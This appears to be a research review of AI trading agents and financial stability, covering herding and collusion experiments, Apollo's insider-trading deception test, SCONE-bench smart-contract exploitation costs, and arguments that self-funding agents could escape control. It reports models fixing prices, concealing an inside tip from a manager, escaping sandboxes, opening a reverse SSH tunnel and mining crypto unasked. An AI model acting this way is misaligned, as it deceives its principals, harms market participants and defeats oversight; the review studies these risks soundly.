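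Bouchaud limits the rule to orders that make up a small share of the day's volume and that traders carry out neither very quickly nor very slowly. A fleet selling a fifth of a day's volume in a few minutes falls outside those limits and could have a much larger impact than the rule predicts. Sato and Kanazawa expect the impact of very small orders to be proportional to their size, so the rule may overstate the tournament's effect. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes that ordinary price movements are much larger than the average impact the rule describes, so nobody could reliably see the effect of one sale on a chart. According to Bouchaud, most of the impact fades with time, but an exchange does not reopen a liquidated position when the price recovers.

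DX Terminal Pro's markets were thinner than any in the table. Its 12 tokens each averaged only about $80,000 in daily trading, so the rule is of little use for analysing a rush like the one into FEET.

### A herding experiment with language models

The best-known evidence that AI agents might calm markets comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026) by Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. They repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with language models.

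The participants trade an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, white or blue, that points to the correct value 70% of the time, and can also see earlier trades. Before learning their signal, participants say what they would do if it were white and what they would do if it were blue. The computer then selects one participant to trade and adjusts the price, and the process repeats for eight periods. Someone who would buy on a white signal and sell on a blue one is following their private information, and in the study this counts as rational. Someone who would buy on either signal because others have been buying is herding.

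In the first version, following the signal is always the best choice. In the second, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd is sometimes better. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed the signal | 46% | 61% |
| First version: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
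| Second version: followed the signal | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The often-quoted range of 56% to 92% for the models comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), a preliminary draft that used only three of them. In the newer results, the models ignored their signals in 9% of cases, and each time they traded against the crowd, so they never herded.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. In the first version, Llama followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so only 37% and 38% of the time, less often than people. These two models usually acted on one signal and did nothing when they received the other.

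The models also avoided herding when it would have been profitable. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal, ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. The earlier trades implied a value of 83 even with the bad signal, so it should have bought. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would presumably tune its agents for profit, so they might herd more than the ones in the main experiment.

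With the colours switched to red for good news and green for bad, the four models bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of their decisions. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All four models are old by late 2026. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether herding increases when a market is under stress.

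### Why agents can move together without copying each other

Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the rush into FEET, because their experiment gave each agent its own signal. An agent that follows its own information adds variety to a market only if that information differs from everyone else's. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents' main information was the same prices and trading volumes, so hundreds of them could buy the same token while each acted on what it knew. Economists call this spurious herding, but it moves the price just as much as real herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that traders' signals will become more alike if many of them rely on AI to interpret the news.

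The timing of trades also matters. In the experiment, agents trade one at a time and the price adjusts before the next agent decides, whereas many agents in DX Terminal Pro could act within the same few minutes.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents based on Claude or Gemini models. When the agents had a sound estimate of the asset's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

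The second test was harsh, since the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value and no one in the market knew that value was wrong. A real market would contain traders who could profit by buying from the misled agents. The test still shows that agreement between agents helps or harms depending on whether their shared information is right, which a test of a single agent can't show.

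### Steadier markets or shared failures

Agents could make markets steadier by buying, at any hour, when a price falls below an asset's value, and some models stick reliably to a calculation. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through another classic experiment, in which six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60 and higher forecasts push the price up. Human groups formed bubbles in five of six runs. When models traded only with copies of themselves, prices stayed at or very near 60 for GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, while four other models formed bubbles every time.

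Mixing the models removed much of this stability. In a market of six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. In another experiment, one Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five copies of a bubble-forming Qwen model. Gemini first forecast 60, then detected the others' pattern and followed the trend. Although it was the more capable agent, it had no incentive to correct the price because it could profit from the mispricing. It earned more than the Qwen agents and made the price swings sharper.

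Agents can also cause a collective failure when each acts sensibly. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had seven models play depositors at a bank that would survive if enough of them left their money in. The bank failed in 77% of runs. Each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a discount, which gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave. Letting depositors form coalitions with binding commitments cut the failure rate to 26%. The researchers chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, and they did not test people for comparison, so the 77% does not show that agents panic more than humans. Leveraged traders have a similar incentive, since whoever sells first gets a better price.

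Measures that protect one agent, such as automatic stop losses, can increase the danger when many agents use them. If 10,000 agents all set their stops 2% below similar purchase prices, a small fall could make them all sell at once. Xia and colleagues list this as a plausible but unobserved risk. An operator could reduce it by varying its agents' stop levels and limiting how much of one asset they may hold in total, but neither measure would coordinate agents run by different companies.

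### What central banks and international bodies have said

Official bodies at first worried mainly about how few companies supplied the models. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned about reliance on a few model providers and about correlated trading. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report listed herding among the most commonly cited risks of AI in capital markets. Hansen and Lee cite a related concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) that market concentration could make AI trading more correlated.

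In a December 2025 report, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, looked more closely at behavior. Ross and colleagues cite the report for the concern that, as institutions adopt similar models, their decisions may become more uniform, harder to supervise and more dependent on unreliable outputs. These are warnings about possible effects, not findings that AI agents have already destabilised a market.

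Research presented to central banks in 2026 reached mixed conclusions. Hansen and Lee presented their more reassuring results in June at a joint conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper by the finance professor Itay Goldstein for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, described simulations in which trading programs learned by trial and error to collude, and to push a price above its justified level and profit as it came back down. The programs were not language models. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a simulation. His argument doesn't account for competitors in a real market, who may respond in ways the simulations leave out.

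Goldstein adds that researchers face a practical obstacle because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Ross and colleagues want regulators to test whole populations of models for correlated behavior, as well as testing each model alone. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that such a test would have to record which agents place orders after different kinds of news, because a list of installed models would not show this.

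## Collusion, inside information and contract theft

Errors, attacks and herding caused the harm described so far. An agent told only to make money might also use methods its owner never ordered, such as fixing prices with a rival, trading on an inside tip or draining a stranger's smart contract.

Researchers test agents for harmful behaviour in two ways. In a capability test, they tell the agent to do something harmful and see whether it can. In a propensity test, they give it an ordinary goal, leave a harmful option available and count how often the agent takes it. A high capability score may be a poor guide to what an agent would do unprompted.

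### Why two traders might both hold back

Goldstein's warning about collusion comes from simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). The paper models a market in which two speculators learn an asset's true value before anyone else. Each wants to buy when the price is too low, but every purchase raises the price for both.

Suppose the price is $12 below the true value, every 1,000 shares bought raises it by $1, and both speculators pay the final price.

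| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both speculators earn 12.5% more by holding back, but either could earn still more by trading more while the other holds back. Their restraint also gives other investors a less accurate price, which stops $6 short of the true value instead of $4. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the speculators earn more than they would by competing, even if they never agreed to anything.

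### Learning by trial and error

In the simulations, each speculator is a program that uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, x), of how much it will earn in the long run by placing order x in situation s. The situation consists of the asset's current value and the value and price in the previous period. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

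Here π is the profit from the trade, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The factor ρ (0.95 in the main runs) sets the weight of future profits, and α (0.01 in the main runs) sets the weight of each new result. For example, suppose the old estimate is 100, the trade loses 200, and the best estimate for the next situation is 100. The new estimate is then 97.95. With α at 0.1, it would be 79.5, and one unlucky trade could permanently stop the program from choosing that order.

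At first the program picks orders at random to fill in the table. Later it nearly always picks the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran each market 1,000 times and waited until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. The programs could not communicate, and their code contained no instruction to cooperate.

### Punishment and pruning

The programs ended up holding back for two different reasons, depending on the market.

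One reason is punishment, which appeared in markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore the latest news, buying whenever the price is below the asset's average value and selling whenever it is above. There, the price shows how heavily the speculators traded. Both programs start by trading heavily and earning little, so they attach low estimates of future profit to situations where the price has just moved a long way. After a moderate price move, a heavy order leads straight into such a situation, so its estimate falls too. Eventually the estimate for a light order is higher, and both programs switch to light orders.

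Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to trade more heavily for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next, both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables, the profit above the competitive level disappeared, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it. With the threat in place, the programs earned about 10% more than competitors would, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have earned.

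The programs observed only the price, so they could not distinguish a rival's cheating from a burst of random orders. A burst equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average, but bursts of 2.5% to 15% all triggered about the same punishment.

The other reason is a shared learning error, which the paper calls over-pruning and Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In a market with a lot of random trading, a heavy order sometimes coincides with a wave of random orders in the same direction and loses badly. The program then lowers its estimate of how much heavy orders earn and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. After a lucky heavy order, it tries again, and further results correct the estimate. Only the underestimates last, so the programs gradually stop placing heavy orders. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily in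 this market, it made more money and its rival did not react.

| | Little random trading | Much random trading |
|---|---|---|
| Many investors who ignore news | Punishment | Over-pruning |
| Few such investors | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |

Collusion was weaker when the amount of random trading was moderate than when it was very low or very high. Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank reports no collusion at moderate amounts, but the 2025 draft reports profits above the competitive level across the whole range.

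Both routes to collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Collusion based on punishment weakened once there were four or more speculators, but collusion from over-pruning grew stronger as the number rose from two to nine, because each added speculator had the same flaw. Better learning would largely remove the second kind, since the extra profits mostly vanished when α was very small. A speculator with a more careful program would also have a strong incentive to use it against a careless rival.

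Manipulating prices required a more advanced form of Q-learning that can plan ahead. Programs using it made their money from traders who buy whatever has been rising, as some of DXRG's agents did.

### Objections to the simulations

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion": "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection is stronger for over-pruning, where neither program does anything to make the other cooperate, than for punishment, which works much as it does in a human cartel. Either way, the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount of money, although the lack of intent may matter a great deal in law.

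A more practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, that would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years, in a market whose basic conditions never change. Even at a thousand trades a second, the slowest runs would take about 19 months. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes earlier work on dealers who set prices. That work concluded, partly because learning was so slow, that collusion was exceedingly unlikely in financial markets and not a concern for regulators.

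A firm could avoid the delay by training its program in a simulator first, but the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations show that collusion can arise without a plan, but they are weak evidence that it is already happening on exchanges.

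### Language models as traders

A language model that trades from a prompt could collude without millions of periods of trial and error, because its training data includes plenty of material on cartels and price wars.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested both kinds of trader in a similar market. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to deviate from its usual strategy for one period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. High profits alone would not have shown collusion, because traders can hold back for reasons unrelated to their rivals.

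Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders held back but did not punish a rival enough to make cheating unprofitable. This fits the earlier simulations, because their market had no investors who ignore news, and over-pruning is the only route to collusion in such a market. The language models neither punished a rival nor earned more than they would have by competing, and one of them, GPT-5.5, traded almost exactly the competitive amount. The test did detect punishment by models that the researchers had told to punish, so the lack of punishment elsewhere was not just a failure to detect it.

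Some results only looked like collusion. Qwen3-8B barely adjusted its orders to the amount of trading around it, so it appeared very competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a perfect cartel in a deep one. A regulator who measured only the deep market would have accused it of collusion, and one who measured only the thin market would have missed how badly it was trading.

Tran and Yu trained a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting it. They rewarded the model only for its own profit, and it learned to match each cut. When two trained copies set prices against each other, they kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs their matching made a 10% price cut unprofitable. A company that trains its agent this way and sells it to many customers could accidentally cause those customers' agents to keep prices high too, although the effect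 was fragile and the model was very small.

Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as evidence that real trading systems are safe. They did not test other companies' frontier models or agents with tools, and their markets were highly simplified.

### Language models as sellers

There is more evidence of collusion when language models set prices for goods. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 compete as sellers, with instructions to maximise profit over a long or a short period. Two agents with long horizons set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap shrank to 10% when one of them was told to maximise short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers but was only 3% with five.

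Keppo and colleagues measured prices but did not force a seller to cheat, so nobody knows whether the agents would have punished cheating. In Tran and Yu's pricing tests, only one of nine prompted models, GPT-5.2, punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models did so in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated, so someone monitoring only what the agents wrote would have raised many false alarms.

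Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had three frontier models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one deal, in which all three were buying drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

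Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had also formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier round. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

These results suggest that the models are inclined to collude, since the models themselves proposed the deals. The vending agents could email each other and see a rival's price, whereas Tran and Yu's simulated traders mostly had to infer what others were doing. A brief message channel made little difference to Qwen3-8B, whose messages mostly proposed acting together but contained no threats. Stronger models might use such a channel more effectively. Every order on Hyperliquid is public, so a group of agents could easily check whether one of them had broken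 a deal.

### An inside tip

The best-known test of financial misconduct by a language model dates from 2023. Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, had GPT-4 play "Alpha", an automated trader at WhiteStone, a fictional company under financial pressure. A colleague named Sally told Alpha about a merger that was not yet public, and Alpha later had to report its trade to a manager named Amy.

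GPT-4 bought the shares, then left the tip out of its report, though the prompt had not told it to lie. It made the trade much more often under some system prompts than others. The prompts ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging this kind of behavior.

The scenario is still in use, although GPT-4 is long out of date. *When Agents Collude* (2026) gives examples of how to grade the trader's reports. A report that mentions an "insider tip" counts as honest, while one that cites "information from Sally" counts as deceptive because it omits that the information was secret. This standard is sensible for a manager who has to rely on the report, but it does not establish why the model left that fact out.

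Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, looked into the reason with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov asked each model whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. A model picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so it can occasionally give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov therefore measured which answer each model favoured before it chose one.

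In one version, Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she did not. On average, Gemma's preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models were therefore more inclined to conceal the tip when doing so could mislead someone. The size of the difference depended heavily on the wording of the questions. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

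Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. This result fits less well with the idea of a calculating trader, but it doesn't rule out a financial motive, because the comparison was exploratory and the models did not reliably identify which choice would be more profitable.

Shkolnikov also compared giving the models a reason to conceal with telling them to do so. One prompt included a warning that a truthful report would lead to the loss of the gains. Adding an instruction to attribute the trade to public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov therefore argues that a deceptive report does not prove that the model has a deceptive goal of its own, since the strategy may come from the prompt or from stories in the training data.

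The source of the strategy matters for predicting how agents will behave, because a tendency that depends this much on wording could be common in one harness and rare in another. It hardly matters to the account's owner once an agent has made an illegal trade and filed a false report. Shkolnikov's tests also begin after the trade, so they do not measure how often a model would act on the tip. Both models he tested are far smaller than the best available in 2026.

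### When survival depends on earnings

Apollo's scenario put the model under pressure to perform, and newer evidence suggests that such pressure matters. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated online community, where popular posts earned points. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or those that presented made-up claims about a public figure as fact. The prompt warned that the platform might remove such posts. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to earn enough points to stay in the simulation.

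All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by an average of 15 percentage points, without being instructed to. The shift appeared from the first round, before they had any losses. The researchers attribute it mainly to the threat of elimination.

GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. These percentages match 9 and 14 choices out of 23, so the figures for individual models are rough. The rise across all ten models is much better evidence than any single model's figure. GPT-5.1 did not gain from the harmful choices. Its return fell by more than four-fifths, and the platform removed 43% of its posts, up from 13%.

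GPT-5.1 mentioned a concern about harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme under normal conditions, but only 43% of the time under pressure. A supervisor who relied on the agent's explanations would have received fewer warnings just as its behavior got worse. In a further test, three models that advised a client instead of investing for themselves mentioned harm more often, but they also recommended harmful memes more often, by 9 points on average. This test is closer to how trading agents work, since they usually act for someone else.

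Breaking securities law is very different from posting an offensive meme, and models may be trained much more firmly against it. Still, a developer who writes "you will be shut down if you lose money" into a trading prompt adds the kind of pressure that changed behavior here, with no good evidence that it improves returns.

### What contract theft would earn

A flaw in a smart contract can let an outsider withdraw other people's money. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a crypto trading application.

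In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test developed in a project with Anthropic's fellowship programme. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the researchers gave an agent the code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to write a program that would leave the agent with more money than it started with. They never ran an attack on a live blockchain.

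Ten models, given eight attempts per contract, broke 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Attacks on many of these contracts were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have already learned how to break them. A better test used only contracts attacked after the training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of those 34, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone broke 13 of the 20 attacked after its own cutoff, for $3.7 million.

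Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average. Xiao and colleagues report that simulated revenue from recent contracts doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that trend depends heavily on when models first broke the two large contracts and how much they took from each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw in one of them, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. The share of recent contracts that models could break is a steadier measure, and it rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

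The dollar figures also assume favourable conditions. Each agent started with a million ether or BNB, while a real thief would have to borrow any capital the attack required. The agents knew that every contract had a flaw, so they didn't have to search for vulnerable contracts, which is the most expensive part of the job.

To estimate that cost, the researchers tested GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts launched on one blockchain between April and October 2025, and kept the 2,849 for actively traded tokens that had published code and at least $1,000 available in trading pools. Each model found two exploitable flaws. The table gives the economics for GPT-5, the cheaper model.

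| | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |

A profit of $218 on $3,476 of spending is too small to support a business. The agent found one flaw worth about $2,500 and another worth about $1,200, so the search would have lost nearly $1,000 if someone else had used the smaller one first. A real attacker did use it four days after the agent found it, taking about $1,000. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by the larger flaw and returned it to its owners. Speed matters as much as skill, because the larger flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's trading pools were at their largest.

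Lower costs could quickly make these attacks more profitable. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds. If GPT-5's total bill fell that much and revenue stayed the same, profit would rise more than elevenfold, to about $2,500. This is only an illustration, because the reduction was measured on successful exploits, while most of the bill went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker could also save money by screening out unpromising contracts first.

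Defenders have an advantage here. GPT-5 had to search an average of about 1,400 contracts to find one it could exploit, at a cost of $1,738. A developer has to check only their own contract, and can do so before it holds any money. A single scan for $1.22 could miss a flaw, but a hundred scans would cost $122.

### From ability to inclination

Every agent in SCONE-bench had orders to attack, so its results are about capability. They can supply one part of an estimate of how often an ordinary trading agent would steal:

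chance of theft = chance of an opportunity × chance of an attempt × chance of success

SCONE-bench puts the last term at about 56% for late-2025 models and contracts that real attackers had already exploited. It does not measure the middle term, propensity. To measure that, researchers would have to give an agent an ordinary trading mandate, put a vulnerable contract within its reach without mentioning the flaw, and observe what it does. The collusion and meme experiments used a similar design, but their agents had no contracts to exploit.

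Such a test would need many runs, because even 300 independent runs without a theft would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. At that rate, agents in a fleet the size of DX Terminal Pro's would attempt about 35 thefts if each had one opportunity.

Agents exceeded their instructions in a security test outside finance. Shkolnikov describes how models working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write a working exploit, escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside infrastructure in what he calls the Hugging Face incident. The incident shows that permission to attack one target may not keep an agent from attacking others. But the models had been told to break into something, so it is not evidence that a trading agent would start stealing unprompted. In a much milder case, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a way around Nof1's limit on holding.

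Developers have the most direct control over an agent's opportunity to attack smart contracts. The agents in DX Terminal Pro could only swap approved tokens inside a vault, so they could not have attacked a contract even if they had found a flaw. An agent with a general-purpose wallet and a tool for writing and launching smart contracts could exploit such a flaw, then use the money it took for whatever it did next.

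## Agents that fund themselves: the argument for catastrophic risk

An agent that can make money might use it to pay for the computers it runs on. If it could do so against its owner's wishes, it might become very hard to stop. Marino and Juels, cited in the first section, make this argument most fully. They claim that agents with crypto can cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot.

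### Four properties and three kinds of harm

The argument starts from four properties of blockchains, which lead to three kinds of harm.

| Property | What it means | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government stands between users and their money | Autonomy: nobody can block the agent's transactions |
| Immutability | Nobody can erase a recorded transaction or contract | Autonomy: nobody can undo the damage |
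| Pseudonymity | Accounts belong to keys, not to named people | Anonymity: nobody can trace the harm to a particular agent |
| Trustless transactions | A smart contract pays out automatically once its conditions hold | Automaticity: strangers will work for an agent without having to trust it |

Marino and Juels apply all of this to one example. A user gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying early depositors with later depositors' money. Suppose each person deposits $100, the contract promises $150 back, and the agent takes 10% of every deposit. The agent makes $1,000 from 100 depositors. The other $9,000 pays 60 of them, and the remaining 40 lose their deposits.

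Nobody can delete the contract, so it can keep taking deposits after someone switches the agent off. Investigators can see the address that launched it but may not be able to connect that address to an agent, which could be launching more schemes. In the last step, the agent bets some of the money it has taken in on the deaths of political figures, then publishes a second contract offering a bounty for killing them.

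The first part is realistic because people have already done it. Forsage, a scheme that Marino and Juels cite, ran on smart contracts and took more than $300 million, according to US regulators. The regulators couldn't delete the contracts, but in 2022 they charged 11 people who had founded or promoted the scheme. A pyramid scheme must constantly recruit new depositors, and an agent would have to do so on websites that can ban it.

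The bounty is much more speculative. A smart contract cannot check what happened in the physical world, so it relies on an outside data source called an oracle. Whoever runs the oracle can refuse to report a murder. Marino and Juels do require that the contract be able to verify that the job was done, but for most crimes this is the hardest condition to meet.

### Money as an instrumental goal

Safety researchers distinguish between a terminal goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. Money helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different tasks might all try to acquire it. Marino and Juels also describe a simpler route called reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated objective but not its developer's intention. Cryptocurrency offers many such shortcuts. For example,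 an agent told to gain followers on X could use it to buy them.

This argument is stronger for longer tasks. An agent with an hour to fix a software bug gains nothing by spending half of it earning money, but an agent that runs for months with an open-ended goal might gain a lot.

Trading agents are unusual because their users already give them the goal of making money. Their instrumental goal would be to stay switched on, since an agent that is off earns nothing. In the meme experiment described in the previous section, models made more harmful choices when they had to earn points to stay in the simulation. A developer who requires an agent to pay its own computing bills puts it in the same position with real money.

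### The chain to catastrophe

A pyramid scheme would be harmful but limited. Marino and Juels don't set out the route to catastrophe as a list, but it needs all of the following:

1. The agent gains enough money to cover its running costs.
2. It keeps control of the money, even if its owner or the authorities try to take it away.
3. It uses the money to buy computing power or human help.
4. It resists attempts to shut it down.
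5. It does something that causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

Long chains like this are usually unlikely. If each step had a 10% chance once the earlier ones had happened, any one agent would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the chain. But Marino and Juels cite an estimate that as many as a million AI agents already use blockchains, and at those odds about ten would be expected to complete it. The calculation shows only that a low risk for each agent does not guarantee a low risk overall. The 10% is arbitrary, and the agents are not independent, because many of them run on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models could affect thousands of agents at once, but it is also possible that none of the models has such a flaw.

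### Truth Terminal

The most famous AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, launched on X in June 2024. Marino and Juels write that the agent was told about a memecoin called GOAT, began to promote it and eventually increased the value of its own holdings to over $1 million, but their summary omits most of what people did.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the first money, $50,000 in bitcoin, in July 2024 after the bot posted that it wanted funds for hardware and "a chance to escape into the wild". DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes him describing the money as a research grant to the bot and its creator. Ayrey had set up the wallet himself.

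An anonymous person created the GOAT token that October and replied to one of the bot's posts with a link. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that Ayrey asked the bot several times whether it endorsed the token and approved the post after it kept agreeing. The bot can't post anything without his approval. When its answers are bad enough, he generates more and picks another, though he says he tries to choose the one closest to the bot's intent.

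Investors then sent GOAT and other tokens to the bot's wallet, hoping it would promote them. Walker puts the wallet's peak value at about $50 million in one passage and more than $66 million in another. Both figures are based on quoted prices, so a quick sale would have raised far less. GOAT's total market value later fell from over $1 billion to about $80 million.

Truth Terminal is good evidence that an AI character can attract a great deal of money without skill at trading, but not that an AI can keep that money from its owner. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* points out that Ayrey could change the bot's code or end it at any moment. He has since set up a non-profit to own the wallets until the law allows an AI to own property. He wants the bot to control its own affairs eventually, so its independence would come from a human decision rather than an escape.

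### Unauthorised mining during training

A stronger case for a model seeking money on its own comes from the training of ROME, a coding agent developed by a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing the calculations that secure some blockchains.

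The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one case it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that lets an outside computer send commands back in. It also used the team's graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency, although none of the tasks required mining or a tunnel.

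News coverage went further, with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* presenting the episode as an agent going rogue. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it to the old warning about instrumental goals. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that the model had concluded that money would help with its task. *Let It Flow* reports no such reasoning. It calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and error, which could mean a plan to gain resources or a by-product of using tools. It doesn't identify the coin, the amount mined or the wallet that would have received it, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the agent gained any money.

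Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested several other explanations, including a prompt injection and an employee mining on the side. One noticed that the incident appears in the part of the report about preparing training data, so one of the larger models that generated examples for ROME may have been responsible. A malicious software package could also be the cause, because the tasks drew on thousands of public code repositories and such a package can start a miner as soon as someone installs it. The team's statement that the agent initiated the steps is evidence against a malicious package but doesn't rule it out.

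A later post on X, which a commenter attributed to Alibaba, said that a model had been investigating unusually high processor use as part of a security audit and had simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. According to the post, everything happened inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effects. That could explain the miner, but it conflicts with the report's description of a tunnel to an external address and of behavior "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox".

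The incident is reasonable evidence that a model with code tools can take over computing resources without being asked, but without the logs it is weak evidence that the model was trying to make money. It also shows that ordinary network security can detect this behavior, because the firewall flagged it before the researchers noticed.

### What an agent has to earn

An agent that funds itself has to cover the cost of its own decisions. Barton and colleagues report that when DXRG replayed 416 trading situations in June 2026, the replay cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus. The table applies those costs to an agent with $10,000 that makes a decision every 2.5 minutes, or 576 a day, which is close to the pace of Alpha Arena.

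| | Claude Fable 5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | $0.489 | $0.020 |
| Cost per day | $281.92 | $11.42 |
| Daily return needed to break even | 2.8% | 0.11% |
| Cost per year | $102,900 | $4,170 |
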